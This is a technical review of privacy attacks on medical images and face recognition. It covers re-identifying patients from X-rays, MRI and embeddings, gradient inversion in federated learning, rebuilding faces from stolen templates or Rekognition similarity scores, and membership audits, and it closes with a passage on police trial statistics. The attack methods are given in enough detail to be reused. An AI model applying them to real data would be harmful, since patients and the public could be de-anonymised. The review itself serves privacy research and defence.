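The attack matches an X-ray to its report using a vision-language model, which turns both into embeddings, like the face templates used in surveillance. Developers train the model to give an X-ray and its report similar embeddings. The attacker computes the cosine similarity between the X-ray's embedding and the embedding of each report they have, then picks the report with the highest score.

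The researchers used 406,241 pairs of X-rays and reports from 126,804 patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus, a version of CheXpert that includes the reports. They tested the attack on 43,793 pairs from MIMIC-CXR and 29,296 from CheXpert Plus. Both collections publish the pairings, so the tests exposed nobody and the researchers could check every answer. The table gives the percentage of X-rays for which the correct report scored highest, using the two strongest of four public models.

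| Reports to choose from | Guessing | BiomedCLIP, MIMIC-CXR | BioViL-T, MIMIC-CXR | BiomedCLIP, CheXpert Plus | BioViL-T, CheXpert Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.8 | 15.4 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| All in the test | 0.002–0.003 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

BioViL-T, which specialises in chest X-rays, did best. CLIP, a general-purpose model, did little or no better than guessing.

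BioViL-T's advantage over chance grows with the number of reports, even as the attack becomes less useful. It did 15 times better than chance with 100 reports and 50 times better with 10,000, a comparison that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues emphasise. With all 43,793 reports, it did about 66 times better but still chose the wrong report for more than 99.8 per cent of X-rays. The danger is greater when the attacker can narrow the choice, perhaps by knowing the clinic and the week. With 100 reports, the right one was among BioViL-T's top ten for 59 per cent of the MIMIC-CXR X-rays.

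The models used more than the diagnosis to match X-rays to reports. When the researchers filled the pool of 10,000 with reports that listed the same findings wherever possible, BioViL-T's success rate on MIMIC-CXR fell from 0.50 to 0.34 per cent, still 34 times better than chance. Some of this matching is unavoidable, because a report is supposed to describe its X-ray. A radiologist who saw a pacemaker and an old fracture of the left collarbone could also pick out the report that mentioned both.

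As a defence, the researchers retrained only the small final layers that place X-rays and reports in the shared space, using differential privacy with ε = 0.34. With 10,000 reports, this cut BioViL-T's success rate on MIMIC-CXR by 61.8 per cent, to 0.19 per cent. The AUC for diagnosing 14 findings from the image embeddings fell only from 0.796 to 0.794. With 100 reports, the success rate fell by a smaller proportion, from 15.4 to 9.4 per cent.

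The low ε does not guarantee protection against this attack, because it limits what the new layers reveal about the pairs that trained them, and the attack targets other X-rays. The attack succeeded less often because the retrained layers matched images to reports less precisely, an effect the formal guarantee does not cover. An attacker who has the X-ray can also ignore the retrained model and use the original, which is public. The defence is therefore useful mainly when a hospital releases embeddings from the retrained model and keeps the X-rays private.

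Releasing embeddings instead of images can still let an attacker link scans from the same patient. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, considered an attacker who has a hospital's embeddings and some brain scans from another clinic. The attacker runs the scans through the same public model and looks for the closest match among the hospital's embeddings. They tested five models, none of which had been trained to identify people. With the most revealing model, the closest match came from the same patient more than 90 per cent of the time in the OASIS-2 collection and up to 99 per cent in MIRIAD.

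The collections were small, with 150 people in OASIS-2 and 69 in MIRIAD, and every scan had at least one other from the same person to match. Some MIRIAD patients had 12 scans over nine visits, so the closest match counted in the 99 per cent result could be a scan from the same day. The OASIS-2 result is stronger evidence because its follow-up scans extend over several years.

Bajar and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict each patient's recorded sex from the embeddings. On patients it had not trained on, its average accuracy across the two sexes was 91 per cent for OASIS-2 and 96 per cent for MIRIAD. Embeddings of medical images therefore need similar protection to face templates, which attackers may be able to use to rebuild a face (see the next section).

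### The image itself: matching two X-rays

Attempts to anonymize images can fail. In 2017, Google cancelled the release of 100,000 chest X-rays two days before publication because the US National Institutes of Health had warned that they still contained personal information. *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature* (Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues, 2022) recounts this case and shows that X-rays without names can still be matched to one another.

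Researchers trained a network on 800,000 pairs of chest X-rays, half of them from the same patient. The network passes both images through identical branches and combines the results into one score for how likely the images are to show the same person. On 100,000 new pairs, it had an AUC of 0.994. It relied mainly on anatomy, such as the shape of the ribs and lungs, and new diseases hardly affected its performance. A version of the network recognised 97 per cent of same-patient pairs taken less than a year apart and 86 per cent of those taken twelve years apart. The best network had an AUC of 0.987 on CheXpert, a dataset it had not been trained on.

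An attacker would need an X-ray he knows is his target's. He could then search a public collection for the target's other X-rays and read the attached diagnoses. The network wrongly matched 1.8 per cent of pairs from different patients, so comparing one X-ray with all 112,120 in the collection would produce about 2,000 false matches. Ranking the images by similarity works much better. In the researchers' search test, the top result came from the right patient 99.6 per cent of the time. But a search returns a top result even when the target is not in the collection, and the attacker would not know whether the target was in it.

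Hospitals could use the same method to protect patients. *Patient Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning for Preventing Human Errors* (Ueda and Morishita, 2023) presents a similar network for finding X-rays filed under the wrong person's name.

### The image itself: faces in head scans

An MRI or CT scan of the head also records the surface of the face, and software can turn this into a portrait. In 2019, Schwarz and others matched about 83 per cent of head scans to photographs of the same people, according to *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025). Later tests with Microsoft's commercial face recognition software reached 98 per cent. Microsoft then began restricting access to it, so Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues tested free software on scans and photographs of 182 people (*Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants*, 2025). This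 software matched up to 59 per cent correctly, according to *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026).

These rates apply to small groups in which every scan has a matching photograph. This is similar to the situation of someone who suspects that a neighbour took part in a study and compares the neighbour's photograph with the study's scans. The *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* points out that it is much harder to start with an unknown scan and search the whole population for the person it belongs to.

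Research archives often remove or replace the face in a scan before sharing it, which is called defacing. How well this protects identity varies between tests. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data*, a 2024 study by Jwa and others, simulated matching defaced scans to larger groups of people. Pernet and colleagues report that 9.6 per cent of matches were correct with 157 candidates, 0.8 per cent with 6,500 and 0.03 per cent with 865,000. According to *Restricted access data in the neurosciences*, an earlier study by Schwarz and others matched about 30 per cent of scans after defacing.

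Some defacing programs remove more than others. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a large research project, compared four programs on 183 scans before adopting mri_reface. *Implementation and Validation of Face De-Identification (de-facing) in ADNI-4* reports that the two most thorough programs also removed the ears, and that mri_reface did not alter the brain in any image.

Defacing leaves the brain, whose shape also differs from person to person. Bajar and colleagues cite their own earlier test, in which they re-identified 66 to 73 per cent of people from brain features after defacing. *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures* (2026) matched scans almost perfectly after removing the whole skull from the images. The method used standard image processing and compared the images directly, without a trained network. It worked across different scanners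 and in people with cognitive decline.

Removing the face from a brain scan is still worthwhile because it makes ordinary photographs much less useful to an attacker, and photographs are far easier to obtain than brain scans. To identify someone from the shape of their brain, an attacker needs a second scan of the same person with a name attached. Pernet and colleagues therefore asked experts to rate 34 types of brain data separately on how easily each could distinguish a person and how easily it could reveal who that person was. The ratings suggested that researchers could share 38 to 67 per cent of the types with minimal restrictions. The ratings are judgements rather than measured risks, and they exclude brains with visible abnormalities, which may be easier to recognise.

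The experiment in *MirrorNet* (Simkó, 2026) does not support its claim to recover recognisable faces from CT scans of the pelvis. Simkó had no photographs of the patients, so he assigned each scan a photograph of an unrelated man and trained a network to produce that photograph. The network therefore could not have learned what the patients looked like, and the resemblance he reports, including skin tone, is no evidence that a pelvic scan reveals a face.

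### The image itself: race

An image may also reveal personal attributes of an unnamed patient. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally believed nobody could do. The networks achieved an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms. The X-ray and CT ranges include tests on collections from other hospitals.

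The researchers looked for indirect clues that might explain the result. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses alone predicted it with an AUC of at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. The networks could also predict race when trained on images from a single machine or hospital. Images at 160 by 160 pixels or larger gave an AUC above 0.95, and even images of 4 by 4 pixels did better than guessing. In most cases, one-ninth of the picture was almost as informative as the whole.

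These tests rule out several simple explanations, but they do not identify what the networks used. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at other hospitals. They predicted race less accurately, and did so through other differences between the racial groups. Gichoya and colleagues' result therefore does not apply to every kind of medical image, but this does not refute it, because these videos may contain less of the relevant information than X-rays.

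Chest X-rays still contain information about a patient's race after a hospital deletes race from the record. Cropping or blurring the images does not reliably remove this information and could also hide signs of disease. Models still predicted race from blurred X-rays with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.72.

### The trained model

Whether a trained model reveals attributes beyond what an attacker could guess is a separate question. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, studied attackers who know part of a person's record and want to fill in a missing entry. Without the model, the attacker can use statistics about similar people, a method called imputation. If v is what he knows and t is a possible value of the missing entry, he chooses

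the t that maximises P(t | v)

With the model, he can enter each possible value and see how confident the model is in the record's known label. Calling that confidence c(t), he chooses

the t that maximises P(t | v) · c(t)

On Texas hospital records, always guessing the most common ethnicity was right 72 per cent of the time. Imputation, which estimates the missing entry from the known part of the record, did no better. An attack that combined imputation with the model's confidence was right 74 per cent of the time, while three other attacks that did not use imputation were right only 58 to 64 per cent of the time.

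The researchers then gave attackers less information about the population and asked them to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. The table shows what percentage of those patients were Hispanic.

| Method | 5,000 known records | 500 known records | 50 known records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no model | 62 | 39 | 24 |
| Black-box attack | 60 | 42 | 33 |
| White-box attack | 64 | 51 | 50 |

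The white-box attacker looked for internal units of the network whose activity correlated with the missing attribute. This doubled the success rate of an attacker who had only 50 records. But an attacker with 5,000 records and no model did better than the white-box attacker with 50, so the model mostly served as a substitute for population data.

The attacks worked equally well on people inside and outside the training data. For example, a hypothetical model might raise an attacker's accuracy in guessing whether someone smokes from 60 to 70 per cent for both groups. Differential privacy limits only the difference between the two groups, which is already zero here, so it does not prevent this rise. Some researchers regard such population patterns as ordinary science. Jayaraman and Evans agree with those who call them a privacy risk when they help someone guess facts about an individual, which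 seems right.

These comparisons have also been useful in other fields. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) describes an attack that reconstructed census records. The attack's success looked much less alarming after Ruggles and Van Riper showed how many records a random reconstruction would get right.

A low average success rate for attribute inference does not show that every group is safe, and the same was true of membership inference. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) describes attacks that first look for the groups on which attribute inference works best and then target them. The attacks performed better as the attackers narrowed their targets. The paper compares these attacks with imputation aimed at selected groups in the same way, which is the right control.

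All these experiments used tables of personal data. The black-box attacks do not transfer directly to X-ray classifiers, which usually have no input for race or smoking that an attacker could vary. There is therefore much stronger evidence that attributes can be read from a medical image than that a trained classifier leaks them. Askari and Golnari also found that patients whose demographics were easy to read were no easier to identify as members of the training set.

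### Updates in federated learning

An attacker can sometimes reconstruct a hospital's images from the updates it sends in federated learning. The simplest case is a network whose first layer multiplies the image x by weights W and adds constants b. Suppose a hospital trains on one image, and let gᵢ be the amount by which the loss responds to output i of that layer. The gradients that the hospital sends include

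for row i of the weights: gᵢ · x
for constant i: gᵢ

Dividing the first by the second gives x, the exact image, unless gᵢ is zero. With two images in the batch, the same division gives only a blend of them:

(gᵢ₁ · x₁ + gᵢ₂ · x₂) / (gᵢ₁ + gᵢ₂)

Most image networks have a different kind of first layer, so the attacker has to search instead. He starts with noise, x′, computes the gradient it would produce, and keeps adjusting it to find

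the x′ that minimises ‖gradient(x′) − gradient(x)‖²

Attackers recover images best when they see one hospital's gradient from a single image and know the model's current parameters. Larger batches make recovery harder because they mix images together. Taking several training steps before each update also makes it harder, because each step changes the parameters. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using the average and spread of the current batch, also hinders standard attacks.

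Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, tested whether an attacker could recover training images from a model that turns brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans for planning radiotherapy. The model generates images rather than classifying them. The data came from 102 patients at five centres, four of which trained the model. Training normally used eight slices at a time, but the researchers reduced this to one to help the attacker. After 30,000 search steps, the attack recovered only coarse anatomy, and structural similarity to the original, which equals 1 for identical images, was at most 0.16.

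This result is reassuring about the attack tested, which used an early search method, but not about every possible attack. Newer methods use image generators to fill in missing detail. That detail could look convincing without being true, so a sharper picture would not necessarily reveal more about the patient. The result also does not apply directly to classifiers, because a classifier's gradient depends on a short diagnostic label, while this model's depends on a whole CT image.

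An attacker who already had a patient's MRI and CT scans could learn much more from the same updates. To test whether a centre had trained on those scans, the attacker could compute the gradient for them and compare its direction with each centre's update. This membership attack had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. Checking whether known scans were used is much easier than reconstructing an image from noise, so a failed reconstruction does not show that updates are private.

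Secure aggregation hides the individual updates. In a simple version, two hospitals agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The server receives two meaningless values, but the random numbers cancel out when it adds them up. With this defence, the membership AUC ranged from 0.23 to 0.56 and the quality of the synthetic scans did not suffer. Raggio and colleagues call these values near random, but an attacker who reversed the predictions that scored 0.23 would score 0.77. The low value may be due to chance, since each centre had only 14 to 29 patients, and a larger test would be needed to find out.

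## What face recognition models and stored face templates reveal

Template inversion turns a face template back into a usable face. Reconstructing a hospital's images from federated updates is difficult, but template inversion is much easier because developers train the face recognition network to keep whatever distinguishes one person from another. Templates can also reveal a person's sex and other attributes, and the network that computes them can reveal whose photographs were used to train it.

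### Three groups of people

These attacks expose three groups of people, who are easy to confuse.

| Group | What exists about them | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data | Traces in the network's parameters | That the developer used their photographs |
| People on the watchlist | A stored photograph and template | Their face, their sex and that they are on the list |
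| Passers-by | A template, for a moment or for as long as the system keeps it | Their face, their sex and that they walked past |

A face recognition model's training data is separate from the watchlists it is used with, so removing someone from one does not remove them from the other. The training data may include people who have never dealt with the police, such as someone whose holiday photographs a developer scraped.

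Passers-by face little risk from a theft of stored templates if the system deletes theirs immediately, as the UK government guide says police systems do. If the system kept them, a deployment that scanned 50,000 passers-by would leave the police with far more templates of people they weren't looking for than of people on the watchlist.

### Turning a template back into a face

Unlike a head scan, which records the surface of the face, a template contains no picture, so the attacker needs a program that has learned which faces produce which templates. In *Comprehensive Vulnerability Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems to Template Inversion Attacks*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2023) built one around a ready-made image generator, which turns a list of numbers called a latent code into a realistic face.

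The attacker generates an artificial face, I, from a known code and runs it through the recognition network to get its template, t. He repeats this for many faces and trains a small network, M, to predict the code from the template. For each artificial face, training reduces the sum of three errors:

‖w − M(t)‖² + ‖I − G(M(t))‖² + ‖F(I) − F(G(M(t)))‖²

The three differences are between the two codes, between the pixels of the two pictures, and between the templates that a recognition network F computes from the two pictures. The researchers also used about 63,000 real photographs, for which nobody knows the right code. In *Template Inversion Attack using Synthetic Face Images against Real Face Recognition Systems* (2024), they used no real photographs, so an attacker does not need a collection of faces.

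In the 2023 tests, the attacker had stolen templates and could run his own pictures through the network that produced them. In the white-box tests, he also knew that network's parameters. In the black-box tests, he knew only the parameters of a different network, ElasticFace, which he used as F. Every target system was set to a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, meaning that it wrongly matches one in a thousand comparisons between different people.

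The table shows the percentage of faces rebuilt from ArcFace templates that each system accepted as the right person. For the printed tests, the researchers printed the faces on ordinary paper and photographed them with an iPhone.

| Target network | White-box, digital | White-box, printed | Black-box, digital | Black-box, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 87 | 83 | 63 | 52 |
| ElasticFace | 78 | 71 | 55 | 46 |
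| Swin | 72 | 68 | 50 | 50 |
| AttentionNet | 67 | 67 | 36 | 39 |
| HRNet | 61 | 61 | 42 | 36 |
| RepVGG | 49 | 47 | 33 | 34 |

Printing the faces lowered the attack's success rate by at most 11 percentage points. The faces also fooled networks other than ArcFace, so a leak from one company could endanger the same person's account at another. Keeping a network's parameters secret did not always make the attack less successful. With templates from ElasticFace, the attack fooled ElasticFace 88 per cent of the time when ArcFace guided the training, and 83 per cent when ElasticFace did.

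These figures apply better to unlocking doors and phones than to street surveillance. With a false match rate of 0.1 per cent and a watchlist of 1,000, about 63 per cent of innocent passers-by would set off an alert if the comparisons were independent. A police system therefore needs a much stricter threshold, which fewer rebuilt faces would pass. The printed faces also did not have to pass a liveness check. Inversion matters more for databases that hold only templates, because a thief who copies a police watchlist may get the custody photographs as well and have no need to rebuild the faces.

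*On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (Mai, Cao and Yuen, 2017) distinguishes between matching a reconstructed face to the photograph that produced the template and matching it to a different photograph of the same person. The second is the better test of the danger to other systems, because those systems will usually have enrolled a different photograph.

### Cheaper attacks

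According to *CLIP-FTI* (2025), early attacks produced blurry faces, and later ones used image generators to produce sharper faces. Large face generators have since reduced the training the attack requires. In *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (2024), Shahreza, George and Marcel started with a model that already turned one network's templates into faces. They trained only a small adapter to translate another network's templates into the form that model accepts.

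Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, trained a similar translator in about one-seventeenth of the time that an earlier method needed. Their translator rebuilds a face in under three seconds. Faces rebuilt from two ordinary networks' templates fooled four other networks an average of 84 and 77 per cent of the time, respectively. The false match rate was 1 per cent, ten times the rate in the 2023 tests, so the higher figures do not show that the attack is stronger. On 500 low-resolution pictures, the average fell from 84 to 63 per cent.

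Han and colleagues also attacked four networks that protect privacy by disguising the picture before recognition. The attack still worked 68 to 84 per cent of the time, because these networks leave the template unprotected. For the commercial service Face++, Han and colleagues report only example scores, not a success rate.

### Rebuilding a face from similarity scores

An attacker can sometimes rebuild a face without stealing a template. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) attacked Amazon's commercial service Rekognition. They submitted 100 chosen faces and recorded the similarity score it returned between each one and an enrolled person.

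Let y be the unknown template and x₁ … x₁₀₀ the templates of the submitted faces, each of length 1 and at right angles to all the others. The score sᵢ shows how far y extends in the direction of xᵢ, so the attacker can estimate

ŷ = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₁₀₀x₁₀₀

If the scores are exact, the cosine similarity between this estimate and the true template is

√(s₁² + s₂² + … + s₁₀₀²)

A hundred scores of 0.064, each far too low to count as a match, would therefore give a similarity of 0.64. Kim and colleagues chose the faces to cover the directions in which real faces vary most. They did not know Rekognition's templates, so they used those of an open network, which arranges faces in much the same way, and corrected for part of the difference. They then turned the estimate into a picture.

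A strict threshold is not enough to stop this attack. Amazon recommends that law enforcement set Rekognition's threshold to at least 99 out of 100. At 99, Rekognition accepted the rebuilt faces 93 to 97 per cent of the time on three collections of photographs. An earlier version of the attack had succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. On three open networks with a false match rate of one in a million, success ranged from 33 to 89 per cent.

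The researchers submitted their pictures digitally, however, and did not test printed ones. The rebuilt faces also looked little like the victims, so an officer who compared the pictures should notice the difference. Someone walking past a street camera can't see the scores, but an insider might, and so would a customer of a service that returns them. Hiding the scores would stop outsiders. Using a network trained to arrange faces differently from open networks cut the attack's success rate to 0.13 per cent, but the researchers did not adapt the attack to that network.

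### Leaked templates and leaked passwords

A face recognition system has to store templates in a form that it can compare. It cannot store only a hash of each template, as a website normally does with passwords, because checking a hash requires an exact match and every photograph of a person gives a slightly different template. *LBFTI* (2026), another study of inversion, lists database leaks, internal breaches and interception in transit as ways for an attacker to obtain templates.

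People cannot change their faces after a template leak the way they can change a leaked password. The operator can switch to a different recognition network, which makes the old templates useless for direct comparison. However, an attacker who has already turned a template into a picture can run that picture through the new network. An attacker who can use the network that made the template may also be able to identify the person without rebuilding the face, by comparing the template with named photographs from social media.

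### Transforming and encrypting templates

Template protection tries to make a stolen template useless and replaceable. In a keyed transformation, the system changes every template in a way that depends on a secret key. The simplest example is a secret rotation, R. Rotating two templates in the same way leaves the angle between them unchanged:

(Rp) · (Rw) = p · w

The software therefore matches rotated templates as accurately as the originals, and the operator can choose a new rotation after a theft. But anyone who learns R can reverse the rotation. Practical schemes use more complicated transformations. PolyProtect combines the template's numbers in polynomials that differ for each user, and MLP-Hash passes them through a randomly weighted neural network and reduces the output to a binary code. *SlerpFace* (2024) rotates templates towards random noise so that image generators produce poorer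 likenesses from them.

Han and colleagues trained their attack on templates protected with PolyProtect, SlerpFace and MLP-Hash. For PolyProtect and SlerpFace, three of the four test networks accepted the rebuilt faces only 6 to 15 per cent of the time. The fourth, MobileFace, accepted 50 per cent of the faces rebuilt from PolyProtect templates and 79 per cent of those from SlerpFace templates. For MLP-Hash, the attack succeeded 55 to 82 per cent of the time. However, the researchers had given every user the same key, although the scheme is meant to use a different one for each, so this result is better evidence against sharing a key than against MLP-Hash itself.

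Using a separate key for each person is awkward for surveillance. A phone needs only its owner's key, but a street system does not know who is walking past, so it would have to try every key. With 5,000 people on the watchlist, it would have to transform each passer-by's template 5,000 times. The computer would also need all the keys, so a thief who took control of it could steal them together with the templates.

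A fuzzy extractor derives the same secret from slightly different pictures of a face, so the system can store a hash of that secret. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) reports that an inversion attack called PIPE had a high success rate against existing fuzzy extractors for faces.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A server can compute the similarity of two encrypted templates, and only a separate machine with the key can decrypt the result. Someone who copies the server's database gets nothing usable. The main drawback is computing time. Comparing one template of 512 numbers with 5,000 others takes 2.56 million multiplications, and encryption makes each much slower, though some schemes can process many numbers at once. Han and colleagues write that hashing and encryption require a lot of computation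 and make recognition less accurate.

Encrypting the templates would not stop the attack by Kim and colleagues if the system still released similarity scores, because the attack does not require access to the stored templates. The system should release only whether a score exceeded the threshold.

### Finding out whose photographs trained the network

The likelihood-ratio test used on medical classifiers needs the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A face recognition network in use gives no such probability, because its developers have removed the part that names people. But training pulls photographs of the same person together, so even new photographs of someone in the training data may have unusually similar templates. An auditor with k photographs of one person, whose templates are e₁ … e_k, can calculate the average similarity over all pairs:

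[2 / (k(k − 1))] · Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), for i < j

Suppose three photographs of a woman have similarity scores of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, an average of 0.75. If comparable people outside the training data average 0.65, and their averages vary little from person to person, she was probably in the training data.

FACE-AUDITOR, a tool by Chen and others, checks whether a person was in the training data of a few-shot network, which learns to recognise a new person from a few pictures. It submits specially designed sets of photographs to the network and infers the answer from the similarity scores. Öztürk and Marcel (2026) report in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition* that the tool's accuracy reached 99 per cent in tests on four networks.

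Öztürk and Marcel trained 180 networks to find out what affects the leak. They varied the network's design, the length of training and the number of people in the training data, and computed four measures of how tightly each person's templates cluster. The table covers networks trained for 40 passes through the data and gives the AUC for distinguishing people in that data from others in the same collection.

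| People in the training data | Best single measure | Four measures combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| 50,000 | 0.79–0.86 | 0.85–0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.64–0.73 | 0.68–0.80 |

The leak is almost total in small training sets and much weaker in large ones, so FACE-AUDITOR's 99 per cent is a poor guide to how well an audit would work on a network trained on 100,000 people. The researchers conclude that adding people was the only design choice they tested that substantially reduced the leak, but their figures show that shorter training also helped. With 100,000 people, the AUC of the pairwise measure was 0.16 lower after five passes through the training data than after 40. A developer would have to check that stopping early did not make recognition worse.

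The choice of comparison group can also distort an audit. Photographs taken from the side produce more scattered templates than frontal ones, so the people in them appear to be absent from the training data whether or not they were in it. Öztürk and Marcel estimate that this effect could raise an AUC from 0.71 to 0.97, and that poor picture quality could raise it to 0.93. The attack on public chest X-ray classifiers had a similar weakness, because its two groups of patients came from different hospitals.

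Re-identification software, which matches people across surveillance cameras, also returns no class probabilities. *Similarity Distribution based Membership Inference Attack on Person Re-identification* (2022) describes an attack that compares a picture with a set of reference pictures. A second network predicts from the pattern of similarities whether the picture was in the training data. Li and others, cited by Öztürk and Marcel, tested six re-identification and face recognition networks. They measured how similar a person's pictures are to one another and how different they are from other people's. If the training footage came from one university campus, a successful attack would reveal that someone had been there.

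### Membership as evidence of scraping

Membership inference tests on a face recognition model usually show only whether its developer used someone's photographs to train it, and the person who wants to know may be the one pictured. Öztürk and Marcel suggest that these tests could help people enforce their right to erasure under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

However, an audit would often give only weak evidence about any one person. Suppose it has an AUC of 0.80, the best result in the table for 100,000 people, and the scores of both groups follow normal curves of equal width. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would find about 13 per cent of the people in the training data. If half of those who asked for an audit had been in the data, 93 per cent of its positive results would be correct, but if only one in a hundred had been, about one in nine would be correct.

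The attacks tested in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) tended to detect groups of similar images that a network had memorised, not individual images. A positive result therefore cannot prove that a developer copied a particular photograph. This limitation matters less if a person wants to know whether the developer used any photographs of her, and she does not need the exact pictures from the training data to run the test. But photographs of a close relative might also produce a positive result for her.

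She would also need templates or scores from the network, which a police supplier has little reason to give her. An audit is probably most useful for persuading a regulator to demand the supplier's records, which could settle the question.

### Sex, age and signs of illness

Anyone who has a face template can try to infer personal attributes from it, even if the person it represents was not in the training data. Recognition networks tend to encode sex and ancestry because these help to tell people apart. Han and colleagues cite work by Terhörst and others, who extracted demographic information and social traits from templates. In Han and colleagues' own tests, faces rebuilt from incomplete templates could still reveal a person's sex and race.

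Some developers alter templates to hide these attributes while keeping the templates usable for recognition. Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and Drozdowski (2021), in *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement*, found a simple way to defeat this protection. People with very similar templates are usually of the same sex, and the altered templates must preserve much of that similarity for recognition to work. The attacker runs a small collection of faces of known sex through the same alteration program, finds the altered templates closest to the stolen one, and assumes that its owner is of the same sex. This guess was correct in up to about 90 per cent of cases.

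This attack needs access to the alteration program, so giving each user a secret key should make it harder. The 90 per cent figure applies only to sex, so age, ethnicity and signs of illness need separate tests. A passing illness should be hard to detect from a template, because training on many photographs of each person trains a network to ignore what changes between them. A condition that permanently changes the shape of the face could be easier to detect.

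## How police face recognition is tested before use

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tests face recognition software for British police forces. Its best-known test covered NEC's NeoFace, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use to search crowds. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Mansfield aimed to measure how often the software recognised them and whether it worked equally well for different groups, but not how well it resisted attacks.

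### The trial in London and Cardiff

NPL recruited 405 people, mostly through agencies that supply acting extras, and added police cadets to cover ages under 18. During five real deployments, the recruits mixed with crowds totalling about 132,000 people and walked repeatedly through the zone of recognition. Staff scanned a barcode on each recruit's badge after every walk, so NPL knew each time the software should have recognised someone. NPL therefore counted misses that an ordinary log of alerts would not show, such as a short recruit hidden behind a taller passer-by.

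The police kept the recruits off their live watchlists to avoid interrupting the operations. NPL later replayed the recorded video against photographs of the recruits and about 178,000 real custody photographs. To count false alerts, it replayed the video against the custody photographs alone. Each measurement used about 4,000 walks. The table gives percentages at different thresholds on NeoFace's similarity scale.

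| Threshold | Recruits recognised | False alerts, 178,000 photographs | False alerts estimated for a watchlist of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79 | 0.00 | below 0.004 |
| 0.62 | 82 | 0.05 | below 0.004 |
| 0.60 | 85 | 0.25 | 0.014 |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89 | 0.30 | 0.017 |
| 0.58 | 88 | 0.48 | 0.027 |
| 0.56 | 94 | 1.15 | 0.065 |

The published identification rate of 89 per cent comes from the fourth row. Mansfield raised it from 85 per cent by loosening the face detection settings for London and replaying the same videos. This was reasonable, since police staff also adjust their settings to suit a site, but settings chosen on one set of videos usually do slightly worse on new ones.

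### How reliable the false alert rates are

The published false alert rate of 0.017 per cent is an estimate. The software made 12 false matches in about 4,000 walks against 178,000 photographs, a rate of 0.30 per cent, and Mansfield divided this by 17.8 to estimate the rate for 10,000 photographs. Dividing by ten again gives 0.002 per cent for a watchlist of 1,000. Both estimates are based on the assumption that false alerts rise in proportion to the length of the watchlist, so they cannot confirm it.

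Twelve false matches are also too few to give a precise rate. If they were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate with a watchlist of 10,000 would run from about 0.009 to 0.029 per cent. The uncertainty is greater than that because only seven people caused all 12.

Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and ten of them are on a watchlist of 10,000. The software produces

100,000 × 0.00017 = 17 false alerts
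10 × 0.89 ≈ 9 correct alerts

so about one alert in three is correct. With a watchlist of 1,000 that still included all ten, there would be only two false alerts and about four in five alerts would be correct. A shorter list would normally include fewer of the people passing, however.

If five of the ten wanted people wear disguises that cut their chance of recognition to 20 per cent, the expected number of correct alerts falls from nine to 5.5, while the false alerts stay at about 17. The police would have no way to tell whether the drop came from wanted people evading the camera or staying away.

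The Metropolitan Police report far fewer false alerts than the trial suggests. According to The Straits Times (2026), the force counted ten among more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025. It has since said its watchlist holds about 17,000 people. At NPL's rate for a threshold of 0.60, a list that long would have produced nearly 900 false alerts. A stricter threshold could explain the difference, since NPL found no false matches at 0.64, and newer software could also have contributed. But at 0.64 the software NPL tested recognised people on only 79 per cent of walks, so the force should not present its ten false alerts and the 89 per cent identification rate as results from the same system.

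Arrest totals do not measure how many faces a system misses. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports that Suffolk police recorded four arrests during three operations in August 2026, two of them in a deployment that produced no alerts.

### Differences between groups

At the default threshold of 0.60, the software recognised Asian recruits on 91 per cent of their walks, White recruits on 89 per cent and Black recruits on 86 per cent. Black women had the lowest rate, 83 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for the other combinations of ethnicity and sex. The p-value for that difference was 0.051, just above the 0.05 limit for statistical significance. Mansfield therefore classed the system as equitable across gender and ethnicity.

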